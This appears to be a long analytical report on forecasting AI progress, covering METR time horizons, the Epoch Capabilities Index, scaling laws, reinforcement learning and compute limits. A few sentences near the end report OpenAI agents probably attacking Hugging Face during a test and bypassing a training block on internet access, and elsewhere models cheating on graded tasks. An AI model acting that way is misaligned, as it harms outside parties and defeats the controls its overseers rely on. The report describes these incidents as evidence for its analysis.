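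In April and May 2026, the panel predicted the longest time horizon at 80% success that METR would report by the end of the year. The starting level was 1.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median predictions were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes. This result already accounted for most of the increase the experts had expected by the end of the year.

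The same panel's long-range forecast is much closer to Cotra's than to *AI 2027*. The experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming that happens, their median year for it was 2050. The definition is demanding: a system must outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a limited cost. Panellists who underestimate benchmark scores may also underestimate how soon such a system will arrive, or they may be right that the scores overstate how close it is. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast benchmarks no better than people who expected them later, so accuracy on benchmarks doesn't settle the disagreement about timing.

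### Why linked misses count for less

The four AI misses in the tournament look damning if we treat them as separate. Multiplying the experts' probabilities gives

$$0.214 \times 0.250 \times 0.435 \times 0.086 \approx 0.002,$$

or 1 in 500. For superforecasters the product is about 1 in 32,000. But multiplying is only valid if the outcomes are independent, and these weren't. The same advances in language models raised all four results. If the outcomes were so closely linked that the least likely one would always bring the other three with it, the probability of all four would be that of the least likely, 8.6% for experts and 2.3% for superforecasters. These are still surprising results, but nothing like 1 in 32,000.

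Statisticians express this as an effective number of cases. If $n$ errors are equally variable and each pair has a correlation of $\rho$, their average is as informative as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent errors. With four errors and a correlation of 0.8, that is 1.2. The true correlation is unknown, but it is easy to see where it comes from. In 2023, for instance, GPT-4 set the MMLU record in Steinhardt's contest, and a specially trained version of GPT-4 set the MATH record. Anyone who had underestimated GPT-4 would have missed twice for one reason.

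Successful forecasts can also be linked. The 684 intervals in the 2025 survey cover only five benchmarks in a single year, so their 81% success rate is much weaker evidence of good calibration than the same rate across 684 independent forecasts would be. One unexpected release that December could have pushed several outcomes outside most forecasters' ranges at once.

### Correcting a new forecast

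Suppose a forecaster predicts that the best score on some new benchmark will be 40% in a year. To correct this for past errors, we can measure the errors in log-odds, which prevents a corrected score from going above 100%:

$$e = \ln\frac{\text{result}}{1-\text{result}} - \ln\frac{\text{forecast}}{1-\text{forecast}}$$

A positive error means that the forecast was too low. RE-Bench has to be left out because its scores aren't percentages.

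| June 2022 | Error | End of 2025 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | +1.94 | Cybench | +1.03 |
| MMLU | +0.44 | OSWorld | +0.57 |
| Something Something v2 | +0.12 | FrontierMath | +0.03 |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | −0.18 | SWE-bench Verified | −0.55 |
| Mean | +0.58 | Mean | +0.27 |

A forecast score of 40% is −0.41 in log-odds. Adding the 2022 mean gives +0.18, or 54%, a correction of 14 points. Adding the 2025 mean gives −0.14, or 47%, a correction of 7 points.

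The difference comes entirely from MATH. If we use the median error instead of the mean, both years give 47%. If Steinhardt's contest had closed a day earlier, with MATH at about 7%, the 2022 mean would have been slightly negative, which would have reversed the direction of the correction and given a forecast of 38%. The correction is therefore too fragile to rely on.

Choosing a year also means choosing a group of forecasters. Those of 2021 were mostly paid generalists, while those of 2025 were AI enthusiasts who had seen the earlier misses. A forecast from another group needs its own correction. For the 2026 panel, the one error on LiveCodeBench Pro is +1.12, which would raise a 40% forecast to 67%, but 15 programming problems are too few to justify so large a change.

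The spread of the errors is more useful than their mean. Their standard deviation was 0.94 in 2022 and 0.68 in 2025. One standard deviation either side of the corrected forecast is a range of 32% to 75% using the 2022 errors and 31% to 63% using the 2025 errors. If the errors follow a bell curve, the score has about a 57% chance of passing 50% using the 2022 errors and a 42% chance using the 2025 errors. In either case, someone whose plans depend on the score staying below 50% should prepare for it to go higher.

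## How to extend a capability trend, and how far

Individual forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did no better than a rule that continued the current trend. Applying that rule to AI requires a measure that keeps rising after single benchmarks saturate. The two most common are the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and METR's time horizon, which measures ability by the length of tasks a model can complete. Both have risen steadily, but the dates people get by extending them can differ by years.

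### One scale from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is based on the statistical model that Ho and colleagues used to show that benchmarks have become harder over time. In that model, an AI model's score on a benchmark is $1/(1 + e^{-\alpha(C - D)})$, where $C$ is the AI model's ability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha$ is the benchmark's slope. An AI model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty therefore scores 50%.

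This lets us compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark and a new model scores 50% on a hard one. A third model scores 88% on the easy one and 12% on the hard one. Let both slopes be 2 and the easy benchmark's difficulty be 1, so the old model's ability is also 1. A score of 88% means $\alpha(C - D) = 2$, which puts the third model's ability at 2. Its 12% on the hard benchmark means $\alpha(C - D) = -2$, so that benchmark's difficulty is 3, and so is the new model's ability. The new model is two units above the old one, but the comparison depends entirely on the third model. If its developers had tuned it to the easy benchmark, the estimate of the new model's ability would be too high.

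Real data contain many such links. Ho and colleagues estimated every ability, difficulty and slope together from 1,324 scores by minimizing the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so Ho and colleagues set them by giving WinoGrande, an old common-sense test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, the original GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a different scale, which puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

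The model assumes that a single number can describe ability, which Ho and colleagues admit is false. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses pictures. A rise in the index is therefore weak evidence that any particular skill has improved, especially one that developers neglect.

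Ho and colleagues also compared their ability estimates with METR's time horizons. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly in line with ability, with an $R^2$ of 0.85:

$$\text{horizon in minutes} \approx e^{3.69\,C - 4.58}$$

For GPT-5 this gives a horizon of 181 minutes. The horizon doubles whenever ability rises by $\ln 2 / 3.69 \approx 0.19$ units. The best models were gaining 0.55 units a year, and at that rate the horizon doubles about every four months.

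### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. It pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person succeeded in one hour and another in four, the length is two hours. When METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

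Each model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of task length. If $h_{50}$ is the 50% time horizon, one can write the curve as

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h_{50})^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the task's length and $\beta$ measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. At $t = h_{50}$ the probability is 50%. The 80% horizon is where $(t/h_{50})^{\beta} = 1/4$, so

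$$h_{80} = h_{50} \times 4^{-1/\beta}$$

A model's 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These figures imply that $\beta$ is about 0.58, a very gentle slope. By the same curve, Opus 4.5 would complete about 28% of 24-hour tasks, and its 99% horizon would be about seven seconds. The last figure is unreliable. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could change the result.

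A 50% horizon is an average across tasks of about that length, and a model's success rate can vary widely from one task to another. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Each task also has to be a single piece of work. A thousand separate one-hour problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because they could be divided among many people.

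### Doubling times since 2019

METR first estimated, in March 2025, that the horizon doubled every seven months. METR (2026) introduced a larger task set, Time Horizon 1.1, in January and used it to re-estimate the newer models' horizons. Combined with the old figures for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, the new estimates gave a doubling time of 196 days, or about six and a half months, for the whole period.

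The recent rate is much faster. In 2025, METR suspected that the doubling time had dropped to three to five months in 2024, but it had only six data points. After the January revision, the online post *METR Time Horizons* put the growth at tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months.

METR updated the measure again on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adding tasks that would take people far longer. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites The Information for the main results, which are that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The update also includes open-ended tasks that need judgement. Models remain weaker on these than at coding, according to Newsroom America's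 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The rounded horizons that Lee lists, together with the new figure for Astra, show when the pace changed:

| From | To | Months | Doublings | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (4 minutes) | o1 (40 minutes) | 21 | 3.3 | 6.3 |
| o1 (40 minutes) | GPT-5 (3 hours) | 8 | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5 (3 hours) | Claude Opus 4.6 (12 hours) | 6 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
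| Claude Opus 4.6 (12 hours) | GPT-6 Astra (about 40 hours) | 7 | 1.7 | 4.0 |

Single steps like these are unreliable. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, so the doubling time for the third step could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 8 months. The last step also compares results from two task sets. But over the 13 months from GPT-5 to Astra, a seven-month doubling time would have taken the horizon from 3 hours to only 11 hours.

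The ECI suggests a similar pace. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* offers a rule of thumb that five ECI points equal one doubling of the 80% horizon. According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), Epoch AI puts progress at 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025. By Naam's rule, those rates mean doubling times of 4.3 and 3.7 months. This support is only partly independent, because the ECI and the 80% horizon both lean towards programming and other work that a computer can mark.

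### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

When a trend line seems to bend, people can easily pick the curve that suits their expectations. In April 2026 Epoch AI compared eight curves by how well each predicted data not used to fit it. The comparison covered four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning problems.

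For the ECI, the researchers first fitted each curve to results up to June 2024 and checked its predictions for later models. They then added one result at a time, refitting the curve and checking again, until the data ran out. They scored each curve mainly by the typical size of its errors over the six months after each cut-off. The main conclusions held when they chose models in different ways, for example by keeping only those that set a record on release.

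On the first three measures, a single straight line from 2023 onwards did worse than curves that allow for acceleration. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, did best. Reasoning models were better from the start and then improved two to three times as fast as the rest. On the METR measure, which has a logarithmic vertical axis, a straight line means exponential growth.

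WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It allows a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, which may explain the difference. But the data covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a change.

The results don't show which curve to extend. On each of the three measures, several curves that keep getting steeper did about as well as the two lines, and Epoch AI says it cannot determine the growth rate precisely. Five of the eight candidates could only bend upwards, and none could level off. A slowdown could have shown up as a flatter second line, but we can't tell from the test whether an S-curve would have done just as well.

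Later evidence from Anthropic hints at a second acceleration. METR spent about 11 weeks examining the company's internal data, including results from unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR cautioned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that results from public models could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no change in the rate afterwards, but argues that results from the unreleased models rule this out.

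A one-time jump and a faster growth rate change a forecast differently. If one release put the horizon a doubling ahead of the trend, the forecast date for every later target would be one doubling time earlier, whether the target was a month-long task or a year-long one. If the growth rate doubled, the remaining time to each target would halve.

### Dates for a working month and a working year

Suppose the horizon is $h_0$ at date $t_0$ and doubles every $d$ months. It reaches a target $H$ at

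$$t = t_0 + d \,\log_2\!\frac{H}{h_0}$$

This projection starts from a 50% horizon of 40 hours in September 2026, when OpenAI released Astra. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach a working month (about 167 hours, or 2.06 doublings) in 7.4 months and a working year (about 2,000 hours, or 5.64 doublings) in 20.3 months. If it doubles every seven months, those waits would be 14.4 and 39.5 months.

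For the 80% horizon, the starting point is the 3.1 hours that METR reported in May 2026 for an early version of Claude Mythos. From there, a working month is 5.75 doublings away and a working year is 9.33. METR finds very similar trends for the two horizons, so the same doubling times apply.

| Target | 50%, doubling in 3.6 months | 50%, doubling in 7 months | 80%, doubling in 3.6 months | 80%, doubling in 7 months |
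|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | April 2027 | November 2027 | January 2028 | September 2029 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | May 2028 | December 2029 | February 2029 | October 2031 |

The projected dates for a working month span 29 months, and those for a working year span 41. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays the date by nine months at the fast rate and 22 at the slow one. The slow rate shows what would happen if growth, which is now faster, fell back to its average since 2019.

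An error in the doubling time shifts distant dates more than near ones, while an error in the starting horizon shifts them all equally. If the true starting horizon is half the measured one, every date comes one doubling time later. If the doubling time is off by one month, the date when the 50% horizon reaches a working month moves by about two months, but the date when the 80% horizon reaches a working year moves by more than nine. Small differences in the starting horizon matter less. Naam reads the 80% horizon of Mythos off METR's chart as 4 hours instead of 3.1, which would bring the 80% dates forward by only one to three months.

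### Too few long tasks

To measure a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails, and by early 2026 it was running out of them. Time Horizon 1.1 had only 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the set as nearly saturated, and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Scoring rules can matter as much as the tasks, since GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon ranged from 11 hours to over 270 hours depending on how METR counted cheating.

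The interval for Opus 4.6 covers a factor of 13, or 3.7 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that range alone would spread any date calculated from this one model over 13 months. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 might have been a statistical artefact.

Errors on individual models affect a fitted trend less than a single point, because they partly cancel. The November 2026 update also found a doubling time of 3.6 months with much longer tasks, so a shortage of hard tasks is less likely to explain the fast growth. The starting point is still uncertain, though, and Faisal notes that the human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates.

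### Errors in the human times

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people, its own peers. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests how much errors in the human times could matter. METR's analysis treats each task's length as exactly known, but some lengths are based on a few attempts, and the average leaves out people who failed. Allowing for uncertainty in the times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. If all the human times were wrong by as much as individuals typically differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 up or down. In every variation, the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10%.

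An error that multiplies every task's length by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time, because it moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so it would move the dates above by about four months at the fast rate and eight at the slow one.

An error that grows with task length is more serious, because it changes the slope. Suppose the three-hour tasks really take three hours, but tasks that METR's experts put at 40 hours take only 20. The growth from GPT-5 to Astra would then be 2.7 doublings in 13 months instead of 3.7, and the doubling time 4.7 months instead of 3.5. The error could also run the other way. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks. If it did, METR's times for the long tasks would be too short for an ordinary professional, and true growth would be faster than measured.

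The time a task takes people may also be an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without the usual assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. The assumption turned out to be roughly right except between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty hardly rose. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

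This finding makes the later progress look more impressive. Between GPT-4 and o1, when the horizon was doubling about every six months, models crossed most of the easy stretch. They then went faster through the harder stretch. The dates above assume that difficulty keeps rising at the same rate for tasks of several weeks, but Fithian's data can't show whether it does.

All these tests cover only the tasks METR chose. A 40-hour horizon on those tasks doesn't carry over to other work. In October, OpenAI's agents completed only 46% of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

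### An exponential or the start of an S-curve

Many technologies grow exponentially for a while and then level off, following an S-curve. Scores on a single benchmark must level off because they cannot pass 100%. The time horizon has no such ceiling, but progress could still slow for other reasons.

An S-curve is hard to tell from an exponential in its early stages. Suppose the horizon has a ceiling $K$ and follows

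$$H(t) = \frac{E(t)}{1 + E(t)/K}$$

where $E(t)$ is an ordinary exponential. Rearranging gives $H/E = 1 - H/K$. When the horizon is at a tenth of its ceiling, it is therefore only 10% below the exponential. If the ceiling were 400 hours, a horizon of 40 hours would be about two weeks behind where unlimited growth at the fast rate would have put it. METR's measurements are far too noisy to reveal such a small gap, yet with that ceiling AI would never reach a 50% horizon of a working year.

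METR gives two reasons for fitting an exponential. It has seen no sign of slowing, and when only the left side of an S-curve is visible, tiny changes in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. The second is a good reason not to publish an estimated ceiling, but it isn't evidence that no ceiling exists. METR has also shown that an exponential fitted the horizons of models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did, but neither of those levels off, so the comparison doesn't test for a ceiling.

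Predictions of a slowdown are easier to check than fitted ceilings. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would probably return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. METR's November update showed no slowing, so the prediction has not come true so far, but it also covers 2027. Anyone who assumed in 2025 that the curve was about to flatten would have badly underestimated the models of late 2026. The continued growth is evidence against S-curves with a low ceiling, such as 50 hours, but almost no evidence for or against a ceiling of 400 hours or more.

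### How far ahead to trust a fit

One way to decide where to stop is to extend several curves that fit the past about equally well and see when they part. Starting from 40 hours in September 2026, three of the possibilities give these 50% horizons:

| Months ahead | Doubling in 3.6 months | Doubling in 7 months | S-curve with a ceiling of 400 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 127 hours | 72 hours | 104 hours |
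| 12 | 403 hours | 131 hours | 211 hours |
| 24 | 4,060 hours | 431 hours | 367 hours |

After six months, the highest figure is 1.8 times the lowest, which is less than the factor of 2.3 that errors in the human times could produce. The ratio grows to about 3 after one year and 11 after two.

A second limit is how far ahead these curves have been shown to predict accurately. Epoch AI judged its curves mainly on predictions six months ahead and tested none beyond 12 months. Nobody has comparable evidence that a curve fitted to these measures predicts well two or three years ahead, and the fast trend is only about two years old.

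It is reasonable to use a fitted trend as a forecast for six months after the latest sound measurement, to give only a range for the next six months, and to treat anything later as a scenario. Each new measurement restarts these periods, unless the model solves nearly all the longest tasks, because its measured horizon is then only a lower bound. By this rule, someone planning for 2027 should allow for AI that succeeds half the time on month-long software tasks. The table's dates for year-long tasks, from 2028 to 2031, are all scenarios.

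## What caused the gains and whether the causes persist

A curve fitted to past scores gives a fair forecast for about six months. Forecasting further ahead requires knowing what caused the gains and whether developers can keep supplying more of it. Premise 4 of the argument from recent progress is that they can. Developers have improved their models mainly by using more computation and data in training, finding better algorithms, rewarding models for solving tasks that a program can grade, and letting models compute for longer before they answer. More recently, models have also helped build their successors, which could speed up the other improvements.

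### Training compute and data

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs. To measure how much extra training compute helps, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted the results with a formula, known as a scaling law:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

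$L$ is the loss, the average penalty $-\ln p$ per token when the model predicts text it hasn't seen. $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training text. $E$ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and endless text, since nobody can predict every next word. The other two terms are the extra loss from the model's limited size and the limited training text. The researchers estimated $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$.

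Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens of text takes about $6ND$ operations, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a bigger model and more text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the amount of text should grow at about the same rate as the budget increases. They then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. With a similar amount of compute, it beat Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens.

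Ten times more compute therefore pays for a model about 3.2 times as large and 3.2 times as much text. Starting from Chinchilla, the formula gives:

| Compute | Loss from model size | Loss from limited text | Total loss | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 | 14.4% |
| 10 times as much | 0.056 | 0.118 | 1.86 | 15.5% |
| 100 times as much | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 | 16.3% |

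Each tenfold increase in training compute removes about 29% of the avoidable loss, so the absolute gain keeps shrinking. The fitted constants behind this figure are uncertain. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) re-fitted the data and got values that imply a reduction of about a third.

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. The supply of text is one limit on this growth. In *Will We Run Out of Data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens and expected developers to use it up between 2026 and 2032. Developers can extend the supply by repeating text, adding pictures and video, or having models write new material, but models may learn less from this data than from new human-written text.

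### Lower loss and sudden abilities

The scaling law predicts a model's loss but not which abilities the model will have. Suppose one token in 100,000 depends on a certain skill, and a model's probability of getting such tokens right rises from 1% to 99%. The loss on each of those tokens falls by $\ln 99 \approx 4.6$, but the average loss over all tokens falls by only about 0.00005. A model can therefore gain a skill without any visible change in its average loss.

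Some abilities also seemed to appear suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. For example, small versions of GPT-3 almost always failed at three-digit addition, and the largest usually succeeded.

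Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that the scoring rule creates most of these jumps. If an answer has ten tokens and all of them must be right, steady improvement on single tokens looks like this:

| Accuracy per token | Whole answers right |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

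The same multiplication made long Tower of Hanoi answers so likely to fail. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities on BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. When they gave GPT-3 partial credit for arithmetic, its scores rose smoothly with model size.

The jumps still matter to anyone who needs completely correct answers. Users of a payroll program, for example, may see little benefit for years and then a lot at once. But a tester can watch the partial-credit score for early warning. Scoring rules also may not explain every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found tasks on which models stayed near chance until their loss fell below a threshold, even under smooth scoring.

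### Better algorithms

Better algorithms give the same result with less compute. Chinchilla, for example, improved on Gopher mostly by dividing the compute budget differently between model size and training data. Astral Codex Ten checked Cotra's Bio Anchors forecast using an estimate that better algorithms overall cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 3.0 a year.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, shows how such gains accumulate. Volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as fast as possible on standard hardware. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, they have cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, in 82 steps that made training 33 times as fast. That is faster than threefold a year, but volunteers can tune every detail to one small model, and some of their tricks may not work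 on large ones.

METR estimated that each 1% gain took people about 16 hours of work, mostly on ideas that failed. At that rate, the whole 33-fold gain would have taken about 5,600 hours, or nearly three working years. METR stresses that the estimate is very uncertain.

METR also had six AI models try to improve on a record from March 2026, each with up to $10,000 to spend per run. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the models' ideas were usable in principle, but many weren't very original. So these models added little when working alone on a program that people had already optimised heavily. Stronger models, or models working alongside researchers, may add much more.

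The main constraint on algorithmic progress is that good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so a chip shortage would slow this progress too.

### Reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks

A verifiable task is one whose result a program can check quickly, such as a sum with a known answer or code that must pass tests. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at each task and the program gives each attempt a reward $r_i$, 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The training software then compares each reward with the group's average:

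$$a_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

The method adjusts the parameters to make attempts with a positive $a_i$ more likely and those with a negative $a_i$ less likely. If two of eight attempts succeed, $a_i$ is +1.73 for each success and −0.58 for each failure. If all eight fail, the attempts don't differ in score, so the model learns nothing from them. The method therefore works best on tasks that the model already solves some of the time.

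Reinforcement learning can produce large gains. The developer DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that this method alone raised a model's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%.

Researchers disagree about whether such training creates new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, gave models many attempts at each problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with enough attempts the base models solved at least as many problems. This suggests that the training made existing abilities more reliable in the models they tested. It doesn't rule out new abilities from longer training on more varied tasks, and the distinction matters little to a user who gets only one attempt.

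In *How Far Can Reasoning Models Scale?* (2025), Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that developers had been increasing the compute for this kind of training tenfold every few months. At that pace, it would make up most training compute within about a year and could then grow no faster than the total. *METR Time Horizons* predicted a slowdown for this reason. The slowdown hasn't come yet, so either developers are getting more from each unit of compute or another cause has compensated.

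Another constraint is that developers need a steady supply of problems that are neither too easy nor too hard, with checks that a model can't pass by cheating. If a model does pass by cheating, the training rewards the cheating. Long tasks also provide feedback slowly, since a project that takes days may produce only one reward, at the end. And for much professional work, no program can distinguish good results from bad ones.

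### More computing at the time of use

A model can spend more compute on a question by reasoning for longer or by trying more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

With $p = 5\%$ and independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 40% for 10 attempts and 99.4% for 100. In practice, attempts aren't fully independent. The user also has to recognise the right answer, so repeated attempts also work best on verifiable tasks. More attempts of the same kind would have helped little on the METR tasks that GPT-5 failed every time.

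Epoch AI found in 2025 that reasoning models' answers to benchmark questions had been growing about fivefold in length each year. Longer answers take more time and cost users more money, although falling prices per token offset some of the cost. Developers can afford longer answers in their own research. Peter Wildeford, quoted by Zvi, puts their use at something like 10,000 times that of ordinary customers. He gives no calculation, so the figure is only a rough guess, but developers may well be able to do more internally than public models can do on ordinary budgets.

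### Chips, power, money and pauses

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, examined whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year. They concluded that a training run about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power and chip production were the tightest constraints. Such a run would need about 6 gigawatts. The largest AI data centre operating in September 2026 had about 0.95 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's ranking.

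Money may run short sooner. *Tom's Hardware* reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion that year, 77% more than in 2025. If a dollar also buys about 30% more computing each year, as Epoch AI has estimated, the amount these companies buy grows by a factor of $1.77 \times 1.3 \approx 2.3$ a year. That is about half the growth rate of training compute. Training runs can outgrow a developer's purchases for a while if they run longer or use a larger share of its chips, but not indefinitely.

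How long investors will pay for this depends on revenue. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first three months of 2026, equivalent to growing 81-fold in a year. Some of that growth came from customers it took from OpenAI, so the industry grew more slowly, and Anthropic can't keep growing this way once it has most of the market.

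In 2026 developers also paused some training for safety reasons. In July, OpenAI found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a test. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, announced on 18 August, and a hold on its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic reported in August that it had paused higher-risk reinforcement-learning tasks for several weeks. In September, the Press Trust of India reported that an OpenAI agent had bypassed a block on internet access during training, and that OpenAI had paused other training and tool use for its most capable models in response.

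A complete two-week stop would delay every date on a trend line by two weeks, far less than the uncertainty in those dates. The partial pauses probably caused shorter delays. Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in August or September and another in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's call for a voluntary slowdown. An agreed slowdown lasting many months would affect the trend much more than the pauses so far, but President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed the idea.

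### METR's study of Anthropic

If AI now does a large part of AI research, the other causes may persist for longer or grow stronger. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) is the main outside evidence on this. METR spent 11 weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October. Its staff saw test scores and figures on training compute, headcount and spending on AI agents, and conducted about 15 interviews.

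This study is the source of the estimate that Anthropic's capability index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Anthropic had reported 1.7 times for its public models, and Infobae explains that the higher figure comes from adding unreleased ones. Based on all the evidence it saw, METR judged that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

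METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the rate rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and without AI's help the rate would now be about 1.2 times the old one. The 80% is a subjective estimate, and outsiders can check very little of the reasoning behind it. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA*, the redacted material included the breakdown of progress by compute, data and algorithms, the forecasts for future models, and the analysis of several bottlenecks.

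Some of the remaining evidence comes from informal staff polls. On average, users of the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gives these answers very little weight. In an earlier review, METR (2026) faulted an Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and noted that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

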